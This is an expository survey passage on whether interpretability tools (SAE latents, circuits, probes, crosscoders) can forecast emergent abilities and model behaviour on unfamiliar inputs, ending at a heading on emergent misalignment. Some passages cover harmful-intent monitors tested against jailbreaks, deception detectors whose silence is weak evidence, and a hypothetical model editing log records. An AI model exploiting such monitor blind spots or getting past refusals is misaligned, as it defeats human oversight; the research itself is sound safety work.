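A single ability can arise by more than one route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers. Models became much better at this when people prompted them to work step by step. The prompt did not change the weights, so the models must already have been able to do the steps. But in early tests, this kind of prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more, so scale also contributed.

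### Whether abilities really appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3's score on short arithmetic problems, for example, stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute and then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. A plausible explanation of a model's failure can also mislead a forecaster. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without any major change to the architecture.

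If an ability has a real threshold of this kind, the features behind it may be absent from every model below the threshold. Researchers could then find at most a precursor in a smaller model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Let $\ell$ be the loss per token, which falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is $p = e^{-\ell}$. If an answer has $L$ tokens and counts only when all of them are right, then, treating the tokens as independent,

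$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L = e^{-L\ell}$$

For a five-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy $p$ from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 raises the accuracy on the whole answer from 0.2% to 8% to 59%. A model with $p = 0.3$ would probably score zero on a 100-question test, so the ability would look absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, and the jump in performance between smaller and larger models became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the original measure. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had listed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

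On this view, the features behind an ability probably exist in a weak form well before the ability shows up in the scores, so a dictionary might include them early. But an outside forecaster could get the same warning by choosing a smoother metric, without looking inside the model. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, even concluded that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. However, forecasters can only get this warning from a smooth curve for tasks that somebody has thought to measure.

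A smooth metric can also give a signal long before the model can do anything useful. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small models on eight tasks such as sorting and multiplication. The probability of the correct answer crossed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. When the probability crossed that mark, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%.

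Some jumps remain when answers can earn partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists examples in French–English translation, questions about the chemical elements and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a better explanation for at least some jumps. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The groups remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

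Let $q$ be the share of runs that succeed at a given size. The average accuracy is then

$$\bar{a} = q\,a_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{failure}}$$

Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero. If the probability of success, $q$, rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the average score goes from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90%. A single run at each size could therefore show a large jump even though only the probability of success has changed. These experiments also had a real threshold, since no run succeeded below a minimum number of layers or attention heads. That threshold was at much smaller sizes than those at which most runs succeeded.

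It is less clear how far this applies to large language models. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B using 80 different random seeds, then retrained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around 25% or higher. But much of the difference between the low-scoring and high-scoring copies came from whether they had relearned the answer format. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites a comparison of full training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially.

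If training runs vary randomly in this way, internal evidence could help where scaling curves fall short. A scaling curve can give the odds that a run of a given size will succeed, but only something measured in the run itself could show whether that run is heading for success or failure. Forecasts from internal evidence would still have to beat strong methods that don't use it. One such method, described in the same survey, fine-tunes small models on the target task, which makes the ability appear at smaller sizes, and measures how the threshold shifts with the amount of fine-tuning data. Researchers used these measurements to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

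### Grokking in modular addition

The clearest case of an internal measure changing before behaviour comes from a network small enough to reverse-engineer completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly got those pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking.

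The finished network turns addition into rotation. It uses a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and works as follows:

1. The embedding converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of the angles $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. From these, the attention and MLP layers work out the sine and cosine of the combined angle $w_k(a+b)$, with the angle-addition formulas of school trigonometry.
3. The output layer scores each candidate answer $c$ by a weighted sum of the terms $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$.

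Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder. For 100 + 20, the sum is 120, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 113, so 7 gets the highest score. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the best wrong one, which would score $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.998. The network used five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one of them usually scores much lower at another. The loss rose significantly when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five from the output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

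They then applied two progress measures to the training run. Restricted loss, calculated with only the five frequencies kept in the output, shows how well the new algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss, calculated on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, shows how much the network still relies on memorisation.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
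| 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network was building the new algorithm while its performance on unseen pairs barely changed. Performance then improved suddenly when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized solution.

Nobody could have used these measures as a warning during that run, because Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network. They also tracked how concentrated the weights were on any small set of frequencies. This measure needs less hindsight, but it rose sharply only in the last phase, when the behaviour was also changing. The researchers said they had no way to predict when the transition would happen.

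According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all evidence for early warning from internals has this weakness. Even the explanation of a finished network may not be final. For small networks trained on a wider class of similar problems, the survey describes three successive accounts of the algorithm, the last of which showed that the first two were incomplete.

### Forecasting an ability from a known precursor

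A real forecast needs a measure fixed in advance. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested one for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting B after A B C A. A model first needs an attention head that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed and recorded when this head formed in each. Induction appeared a median of 975 steps later, and the models developed it in almost the same order as they had formed the head (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps before induction appeared.

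Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in nine out of ten with a different artificial language. The delay did not stay fixed when the learning rate changed, but the ratio between the two times was more stable. The revised rule predicts induction at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the head forms, or steps 5,550 to 6,800 for a head that forms at step 5,000. It was right in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not tried before.

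Howe also looked for false alarms, which few studies of this kind do. In one artificial language, attending to the previous token was useful even without induction. Howe used this language to train ten models that could never learn induction, and the rule gave a false alarm for every one. The false alarms disappeared when the rule required both the attention head and an early trace of copying in the model's output.

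This is good evidence that an internal precursor can support a real forecast, at least for one ability in small models. But Howe knew which ability to look for and which head comes before it, whereas an unforeseen ability has no known precursor. In related experiments on grokking, Howe tried a signal that required no knowledge of the answers. It seemed at first to give a very long warning, but in a confirmation test it produced false alarms and responded largely to the experimenter's changes to training.

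Billa's study offers something closer to a general warning signal, though a weaker one. It measures how many dimensions a model's activations effectively occupy on a given task. This number collapsed early in training and then recovered, and for hard tasks the collapse always came before the ability. But this is weak evidence that a collapse predicts an ability, because the collapse happened within the first 1,000 steps or so on every task, including multiplication in the smallest model, which never reached 50% accuracy on two-digit numbers. Billa's probes are more informative because they could extract the correct answer from the activations before the model could produce it. However, training a probe requires the correct answers, so somebody must already have thought of the task.

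### Following features through training

Researchers can also look for new features directly, without choosing an ability first. The difficulty is matching features between different versions of a model. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one shared set of latents for many versions at once:

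$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\theta} = \mathbf{W}^{\theta}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^{\theta}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

All snapshots $\theta$ share the same latent activations $\mathbf{f}$, but each has its own decoder. If a feature hasn't formed by a given snapshot, the sparsity penalty pushes the length of its decoder vector at that snapshot towards zero. Plotting this length across snapshots shows when the feature forms.

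Ge and colleagues applied this to 32 training snapshots of two models from Pythia, an open series released with such snapshots. Some features were present from random initialization and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, after a period in which the model had learned little more than the frequencies of words and word pairs. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots.

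The study also examined which features matter for particular tasks. For phrases like "The teachers near the desk are", the features for plural nouns formed before those that mark the end of the intervening phrase. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's choice of verb, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it.

Even when features form in a sensible order, they may form after the abilities they explain, as induction suggests. In the larger Pythia model, the features that Ge and colleagues classed as induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Howe found that smaller Pythia models could already do induction after about 2.1 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,000. The comparison is loose because the models and definitions differ, but many of these features may be refinements of an ability the model already had. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025)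 reports a similar pattern, in which features changed from detectors of particular tokens into more abstract ones even after accuracy had levelled off. A forecaster who treated every new feature as a sign of a new ability would raise many false alarms.

Current crosscoders also can't give advance warning. Ge and colleagues trained theirs on all the snapshots together, including the last, and ranked features by their effect across the whole run. A fair test would train the crosscoder on snapshots up to some step, write down what the new features imply, and only then look at later snapshots. The snapshots would also need to be closer together, since those in the second half of the run were more than 10,000 steps apart.

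Features might at least warn of changes that don't show up in the overall loss. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a model improves abruptly many times on particular kinds of data, but the overall loss curve is smooth because these improvements happen at different times. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, found that features for particular subjects appear past certain points in both training time and model size, so a dictionary for a small model may not cover a larger one.

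### Whether new behaviour is mostly recombination

An optimist could reply that new behaviour rarely requires wholly new features. A model might combine existing features in new ways, much as people form new sentences from old words. A good dictionary of the model's current features would then already contain the components of its future behaviour.

Some evidence for this comes from *Features have life history. And we should care*, in which Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven points in the training of two small Pythia models and matched the latents by when they were active. Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. About 50 long-lasting features were especially important, and more than half of them were already present by the end of that period. A classifier given only the features'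 behaviour at step 1,000 ranked future members of this group above non-members about 80% of the time.

But even if changes were 40 times less frequent after the first 1% of training, the remaining 99% would still produce about 2.5 times as many. Grokking is also a clear counterexample. While the network was memorizing, it didn't use the five frequencies that its final algorithm depended on, so there would have been no reason for a dictionary made at that stage to include them.

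Even if the dictionary contained every feature, a forecaster would still have to know which combinations will occur. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, which make about 72 trillion pairs. A token with 300 active latents contains 44,850 pairs, so seeing every pair would take at least 1.6 billion tokens, even if no pair repeated. For groups of three, the minimum is about 65 trillion tokens. Real text repeats common combinations and would leave most of the others unseen.

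It is also necessary to know what a combination does. Let $f(a,b)$ be some effect on the output when two features are off (0) or on (1). The part of the effect that comes only from their being on together is

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

If effects add up, $I$ is zero, and studying each feature separately is enough. But suppose a neuron in a later layer computes $\max(0,\ a+b-1.5)$. Either feature alone has no effect, but the two together give 0.5. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries about this kind of interaction, in which neurons that are harmless alone could be dangerous together.

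Stecher and colleagues found a gap between the separate and joint effects of features, although not a dangerous one. When they removed features one at a time, the long-lasting features seemed no more important than narrow ones. When they removed all 51 long-lasting features from the smaller model together, the loss rose by 0.90, while removing 52 narrow features that were active about as often changed it by only −0.01. The contrast was smaller in the larger model, at 0.52 against 0.24. Much of the effect came from features for low-level matters such as byte boundaries.

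A new combination can also show that a label is wrong. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training text mentions no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron active on the male doctors could represent "doctor" or "male", and both labels would fit the training text perfectly. Testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor could show which label is right, because the two labels imply different translations.

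A list of parts can still be useful despite these objections. Researchers can narrow the search by checking which features feed into the same later feature, but this requires an account of how features connect, which a dictionary doesn't provide. Lee and colleagues suggest examining a model's internals on ordinary inputs to identify other inputs that might cause trouble, then testing the model on those. In the log-file example, a researcher who found latents for editing records and for displeasing a user could set up a task that activates both and see what the model does. The dictionary would help the researcher choose the experiment, but predicting the result would still require an account of how the two features interact.

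## Whether explanations hold on inputs they were not built from

A new input doesn't change the model, but researchers develop their explanations on familiar inputs, where two quite different mechanisms may give the same answers. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment around this ambiguity.

### Two rules that agree on the training data

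The researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of up to 40 parentheses were valid. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The networks could learn either of two rules:

$$\text{equal-count:}\quad o(n) = c(n)$$

$$\text{nested:}\quad o(n) = c(n)\ \text{ and }\ o(j) \ge c(j)\ \text{ for every } j$$

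The string (()) satisfies both rules and )) satisfies neither. The training data contained only strings that satisfy both or neither, so either rule was enough for a perfect score. The string ))(( satisfies only one rule, because it has two parentheses of each kind but the closing ones come first. Li and colleagues kept 1,000 strings of this sort for testing.

The networks differed in number of layers (one to three), number of attention heads, weight decay, random seed and order of training data. All scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but their results on the test strings varied widely. Sixty-six networks accepted every test string, as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nested rule would. Many others fell in between.

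Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the rule using only familiar strings. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and they examined these weights at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. They called a position a violation if the string had more closing than opening parentheses up to that point. In some heads, a single cutoff on the weights separated the violations from the other positions. They classed a head as hierarchical if this held for at least 80% of the relevant strings.

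No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nested rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the test strings, but only 68% of those that did so had such a head. The presence of a hierarchical head was therefore strong evidence that a network had learned the nested rule, but its absence was much weaker evidence that the network had not.

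The study also included an outside forecaster, a statistical model that used only each network's depth, width and weight decay. Each score below is an AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nested rule higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | Networks chosen at random | Networks with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
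| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The predictor without access to a network's internals did best when it had already seen networks trained in the same way. When the combination of depth and weight decay was new, it did little better than guessing. The internal evidence kept much of its value in these cases, so it helped most there.

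Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while a model that has learned the sentence's structure moves the main auxiliary, "does". The models differed essentially only in random seed and data order, so an outsider could not use their training settings to predict which rule each would follow. An attention head that picked out the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted that a model would follow the structural rule, with an AUC of 0.76.

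### Mechanisms that change on new inputs

Most of the hierarchical heads probably don't carry out the nested rule. Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly and measured how the networks' answers changed. Some networks had heads that gave more weight to violations, and these networks then followed the nested rule less closely, as expected if the heads carried it out. A more common type, the sign-matching head, gives more weight to violations only if the string's last position is itself a violation. The presence of such a head predicted that a network would follow the nested rule, but these networks followed it more closely once their attention was spread evenly, so the head's activity had worked against the rule.

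Switching off heads one at a time gave the same result. In the question-forming models, removing the predictive heads made almost no difference, so Li and colleagues present the reversal as proof that it can happen, not as a general pattern. They conjecture that sign-matching heads are side effects of learning the nested rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

Some heads also changed roles on the test strings. All of these strings end in balance, so a sign-matching head should favour the positions that are not violations. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently favoured the violations instead, so even a perfect description of their behaviour on familiar data would have led to the wrong prediction.

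Experiments on familiar data were also a poor guide to which parts mattered. Flattening the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings and become unreliable on others. If language models work the same way, switching off a latent on ordinary text and seeing no effect is weak evidence that the latent will never matter.

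In the most worrying result, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay judged the test strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis. This rule would get half of the invalid strings in familiar data wrong, so the networks could not have been using it there. The researchers hypothesise that the rule belongs to a circuit left over from early training, which the rest of the network overrides only on familiar strings. Many networks that ended up counting parentheses seem to have gone through a phase of using this rule, and none of the one-layer networks trained with weight decay kept it.

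An SAE trained on familiar strings might well have a latent for the first symbol, if the old circuit is still active but overridden. But nobody would have much reason to think it mattered, because it would have no visible effect on the network's answers.

These findings concern attention patterns in toy models, not SAE features. The researchers knew both candidate rules in advance and could compare hundreds of networks, whereas a company usually has one model and no list of the rules that model might be following. Li and colleagues also expect individual attention heads to be less informative in larger models.

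A similar problem has turned up in a real but small language model. GPT-2 small continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to a well-known explanation, a circuit of attention heads finds the names, discards any that are repeated and outputs the one that is left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a sentence such as "Mary was happy", so that both names appeared twice. A circuit that worked as described would discard both names and have none left to output, but the model still ranked the right name above the other about 89% of the time.

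| Mentions of the correct name | Log-odds, full model | Log-odds, circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The log-odds measure how strongly the model prefers the correct name to the other one, with 0 meaning no preference. The explanation in words predicted failure on the altered prompts, but the circuit, run by itself, predicted more success than the model had. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's high scores to the way researchers isolate it. Researchers cut all paths outside the circuit, including those that would carry information about the second "Mary" to its repetition detectors.

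A new search for circuits on the altered prompts found all the same heads and 85 to 92% of the same connections. The list of parts was therefore still mostly accurate on new inputs, even though the account of what the parts do gave wrong predictions.

### Checking a known mechanism on altered prompts

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers can use a mechanism that a model relies on for familiar prompts to tell whether its answer to an altered prompt is correct. They studied a larger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on five tasks: the name task above, judging whether a price lies within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction.

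Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the quantities that the mechanism requires. In the price task, one of these is whether the price is below the upper limit. The method works as follows:

1. On familiar prompts, the researchers find a subspace of the activation that holds this quantity. They know they have found it when swapping its contents between two prompts changes the answer as the mechanism predicts.
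2. They run the model on the altered prompt and copy the contents of that subspace.
3. They paste the copy into runs on $k$ familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, and count how often the output is what the mechanism predicts.

If $y_i$ is the output of run $i$ after the paste and $y_i^*$ is the predicted output, the score for the altered prompt $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[y_i = y_i^*\big]$$

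A copy that works in nearly every run suggests that the model handled the altered prompt in the usual way, and so probably answered it correctly. Another method, value probing, takes less compute but generally did worse. It trains a classifier to read the quantity from the subspace and treats an uncertain reading as a sign of error.

The researchers changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency format, language or wording, and added typos and distracting text. They compared their methods with the model's own confidence and with probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The AUC here is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one.

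| Prompts | Model's confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, language changed | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, currency format changed | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Multiple choice, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Multiple choice, distractor added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

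Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The price task shows why knowing the mechanism helps. The probe did best on familiar prompts in that task, but it must have relied partly on something that changed with the currency format.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the features a model uses are the most reliable ones for prediction, whereas Li and colleagues made good predictions from heads that worked against the predicted rule. These results are compatible because Li and colleagues compared many networks on the same inputs, where a side effect of learning a rule can be a good marker of which networks learned it. Huang and colleagues studied one model across many inputs, where a side effect can easily stop correlating with the computation that produced it. Forecasting the behaviour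 of one deployed model is closer to Huang and colleagues' setting.

This is still some way from anticipating novel behaviour. The method can flag a likely error without the correct answer, but only after running the model on the new prompt. Someone must also already know the mechanism. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers knew only how the model handles the format, and on familiar prompts their method did slightly worse than the model's own confidence. The tests also changed only details irrelevant to the task, so they could not show what happens when a prompt requires a different mechanism.

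### SAE latents against ordinary probes

Huang and colleagues had to investigate each task separately to find the quantities a model uses. If SAE latents were already those quantities, a classifier based on a few of them should work well on unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary probe uses every entry of the activation, so it has more chances to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (2025). They trained both kinds of classifier to detect harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals, and made some alarming requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words they contained. The 3,850 test examples came from different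 collections than the training examples and used jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect even on these unfamiliar requests. The best single latent did worse, although training the SAE further on chat conversations helped. Classifiers that used five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar requests, but their performance dropped more on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had expected.

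Reconstruction error caused part of the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions did slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some information about harmful intent. The team could not explain the rest of the gap. The model might have no single feature for harmful intent, or the SAE might have learned one badly.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification datasets. They tested whether results improved when SAE-based probes were added to several standard methods they could choose from. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on a validation set and then measured it on fresh examples. They picked the SAE-based probe for only 14 datasets, and having it available slightly lowered the average score. SAE-based probes gave no consistent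 advantage when training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

The researchers also trained probes on eight datasets and tested them on altered examples, and here too the ordinary probes generalised better. One dataset asked whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers then checked the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

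Poor choice of latents explained only a little of the failure. On the "living room" dataset, keeping only the latent that a language model ranked most relevant raised the AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024. The main problem was that the relevant latents did not activate on the new text.

A third study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025), found that good latents can exist without researchers being able to pick them out. The researchers searched Gemma 2 for latents that show whether a question can be answered from the information given. On the dataset used for the search, the best latents were about 80% accurate and an ordinary probe about 90%. The researchers then tested both on other kinds of question, including equations with an undefined variable and questions about the ages of people who may or may not be famous.

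Both methods transferred unevenly. Several latents and the probe did well on equations, but only a few latents did well on celebrities, and the probe did not. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each new dataset directly, they found latents that worked, but these were not the ones the original search had selected. Combining the selected latents did not help. A forecaster who lacks examples of the new situation therefore has no reliable way to choose the right latent.

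Defenders of SAEs reasonably reply that detecting a known concept is the wrong test. A probe needs labelled examples, so nobody can train one for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. An SAE doesn't need them, and may be useful for suggesting what to look for. Sam Marks argued in a discussion of the DeepMind results that even a perfect SAE might not lead to better classifiers. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers that depend on a few sensible concepts generalise better, which is a question about classification rather than SAEs.

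Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's. If so, a latent that captured the model's concept exactly would score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on its labels, but might better predict what the model does. The commenter proposed testing whether latents can predict a refusal when the model has read only part of a request. This test would be closer to forecasting than any of the comparisons above.

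The DeepMind team agrees that finding unknown problems is still a promising use of SAEs. In its own project, the team found that a latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless examples in the training data contained questions. The team corrected this before comparing the methods. Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries, but found they could also have made them by checking which ordinary text activates a standard probe most strongly.

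The reply limits what these comparisons show, since an SAE that loses to a probe on harmful intent could still reveal many unsuspected concepts. But the failures on new inputs matter for discovery too. A latent that responds to a concept only in English will miss it in French, whether or not anyone had thought of the concept beforehand.

### Reasoning features that follow wording

Researchers have also used SAEs to look for reasoning features, usually by comparing latents on text that contains step-by-step reasoning with latents on other text and selecting those that differ most. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such latents respond to reasoning itself or to the words that usually come with it. It examined the top 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

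First, they took ordinary web text and inserted a few of the words or short phrases that activated each latent most strongly. Between 45 and 90% of the candidates became measurably more active, some only slightly, although the text still contained no reasoning. In the 14 combinations the paper reports in most detail, 23 to 66% showed a large response.

The language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each of 248 of the remaining latents detected and tried to show that the latent wasn't detecting reasoning. It wrote text without reasoning that activated the latent, and it paraphrased passages of reasoning so that they barely activated it. None of the 248 passed this test as a detector of reasoning. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

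Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might prefer such cues. Suppose the activation on a passage of reasoning is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, and it is spread randomly over $m$ other directions. Each of these has a typical strength of $b/\sqrt{m}$. With all directions at right angles, an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ reduces every strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero.

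With $a = b = 1$, $m = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the cue falls from 1 to 0.7 but stays in the SAE's description. The other directions have a typical strength of 0.1, so only about one in 400 exceeds the cutoff of 0.3. Nearly all of the varying part is therefore lost, although in total it was as large as the cue. The simplified model assumes a perfect dictionary, so this loss comes entirely from the sparsity penalty. The penalty could explain the experimental results, but the model doesn't show that real SAEs fail for this reason.

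The test was also strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to construct counterexamples and could stop after finding three of each kind. A latent that tracked reasoning in most natural text could still fail. The study also looked only for single latents, whereas a model might spread its reasoning over many. Even so, a forecaster who relied on one of these latents would risk missing reasoning in unfamiliar wording or raising a false alarm over text that only sounds like reasoning.

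### Why labels fail on new text

The label for the "living room" latent was correct for every English example but gave the wrong prediction in French. The concept is present when the latent is active, so its specificity is high, but the latent is often inactive when the concept is present, which makes its sensitivity across languages low. Anthropic's researchers measured sensitivity using snippets that Claude had rated at least 9 out of 10 for relevance to a concept. They checked three latents that they had earlier presented as examples for Claude 3 Sonnet, covering brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions, and found all three inactive on most of the relevant snippets. For example, the brain-science latent was inactive on a passage about how nerve fibres regrow after injury, and the tourism latent was inactive on a description of Angkor Wat.

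Other latents in the dictionary were more sensitive but often less specific. The one active on the most brain-science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, whether or not they involved the brain. The researchers had more success with tourist attractions, where they found a latent for the history of such places that was active on every highly relevant snippet. They could not account for all clear cases of each concept, even with groups of latents, and suggested that the SAE might be missing part of what the model knows.

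Low sensitivity makes silence nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a passage involves deception, and a latent is active on 30% of deceptive passages and 1% of others. If it is active, the chance of deception rises to 77%. If it is inactive, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 7.3\%$$

If the sensitivity had been 95%, the feature's silence would have reduced the chance to about 0.6%. To know which case applies, a forecaster needs sensitivity measured on the kind of text the model will process.

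*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test that can be run on any latent without choosing a concept first. The researchers collect 15 passages that activate the latent, ask a language model to write similar ones, and count how many of the new passages also activate it. Some latents that seem interpretable score low. A low score is a more serious failure than missing a remote example of a broad concept, because the new passages closely resemble ones that did activate the latent.

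In preliminary experiments, when the researchers also gave the language model an automatically written label for the latent, the new passages were less likely to activate the latent. At least some labels evidently left out or misstated a property that the examples made clear.

Such mistakes are likely when a label comes mainly from the passages with the strongest activations, which tend to resemble one another. If the passages are all about living rooms and all in English, they don't show whether the language matters, and a person or model writing the label will naturally mention only the topic. Kantamneni and colleagues also found labels that were simply wrong. One latent separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

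Average label scores can also hide poor labels on the latents that are active most often. In the DeepMind team's SAEs, these latents tended to be the hardest to interpret. For example, a dictionary might have 990 well-labelled latents, each active on one token in 1,000, and ten unreadable ones, each active on one token in five. Its labels would be good for 99% of latents, but an average token would activate about one readable latent and two unreadable ones, so roughly two-thirds of the latents active on it would have no useful label.

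## Cases in which features gave warning, or explained only afterwards

A label that fails on some new text could still occasionally give a useful warning. In past cases, the order of events matters most. Researchers may use features to predict a behaviour before it happens, to detect it before ordinary tests do, or to explain it after everyone has seen it. An explanation can easily be mistaken for a prediction. The progress measures for grokking, for example, might look like predictions to someone who forgot that computing them required the finished network.

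### Emergent misalignment

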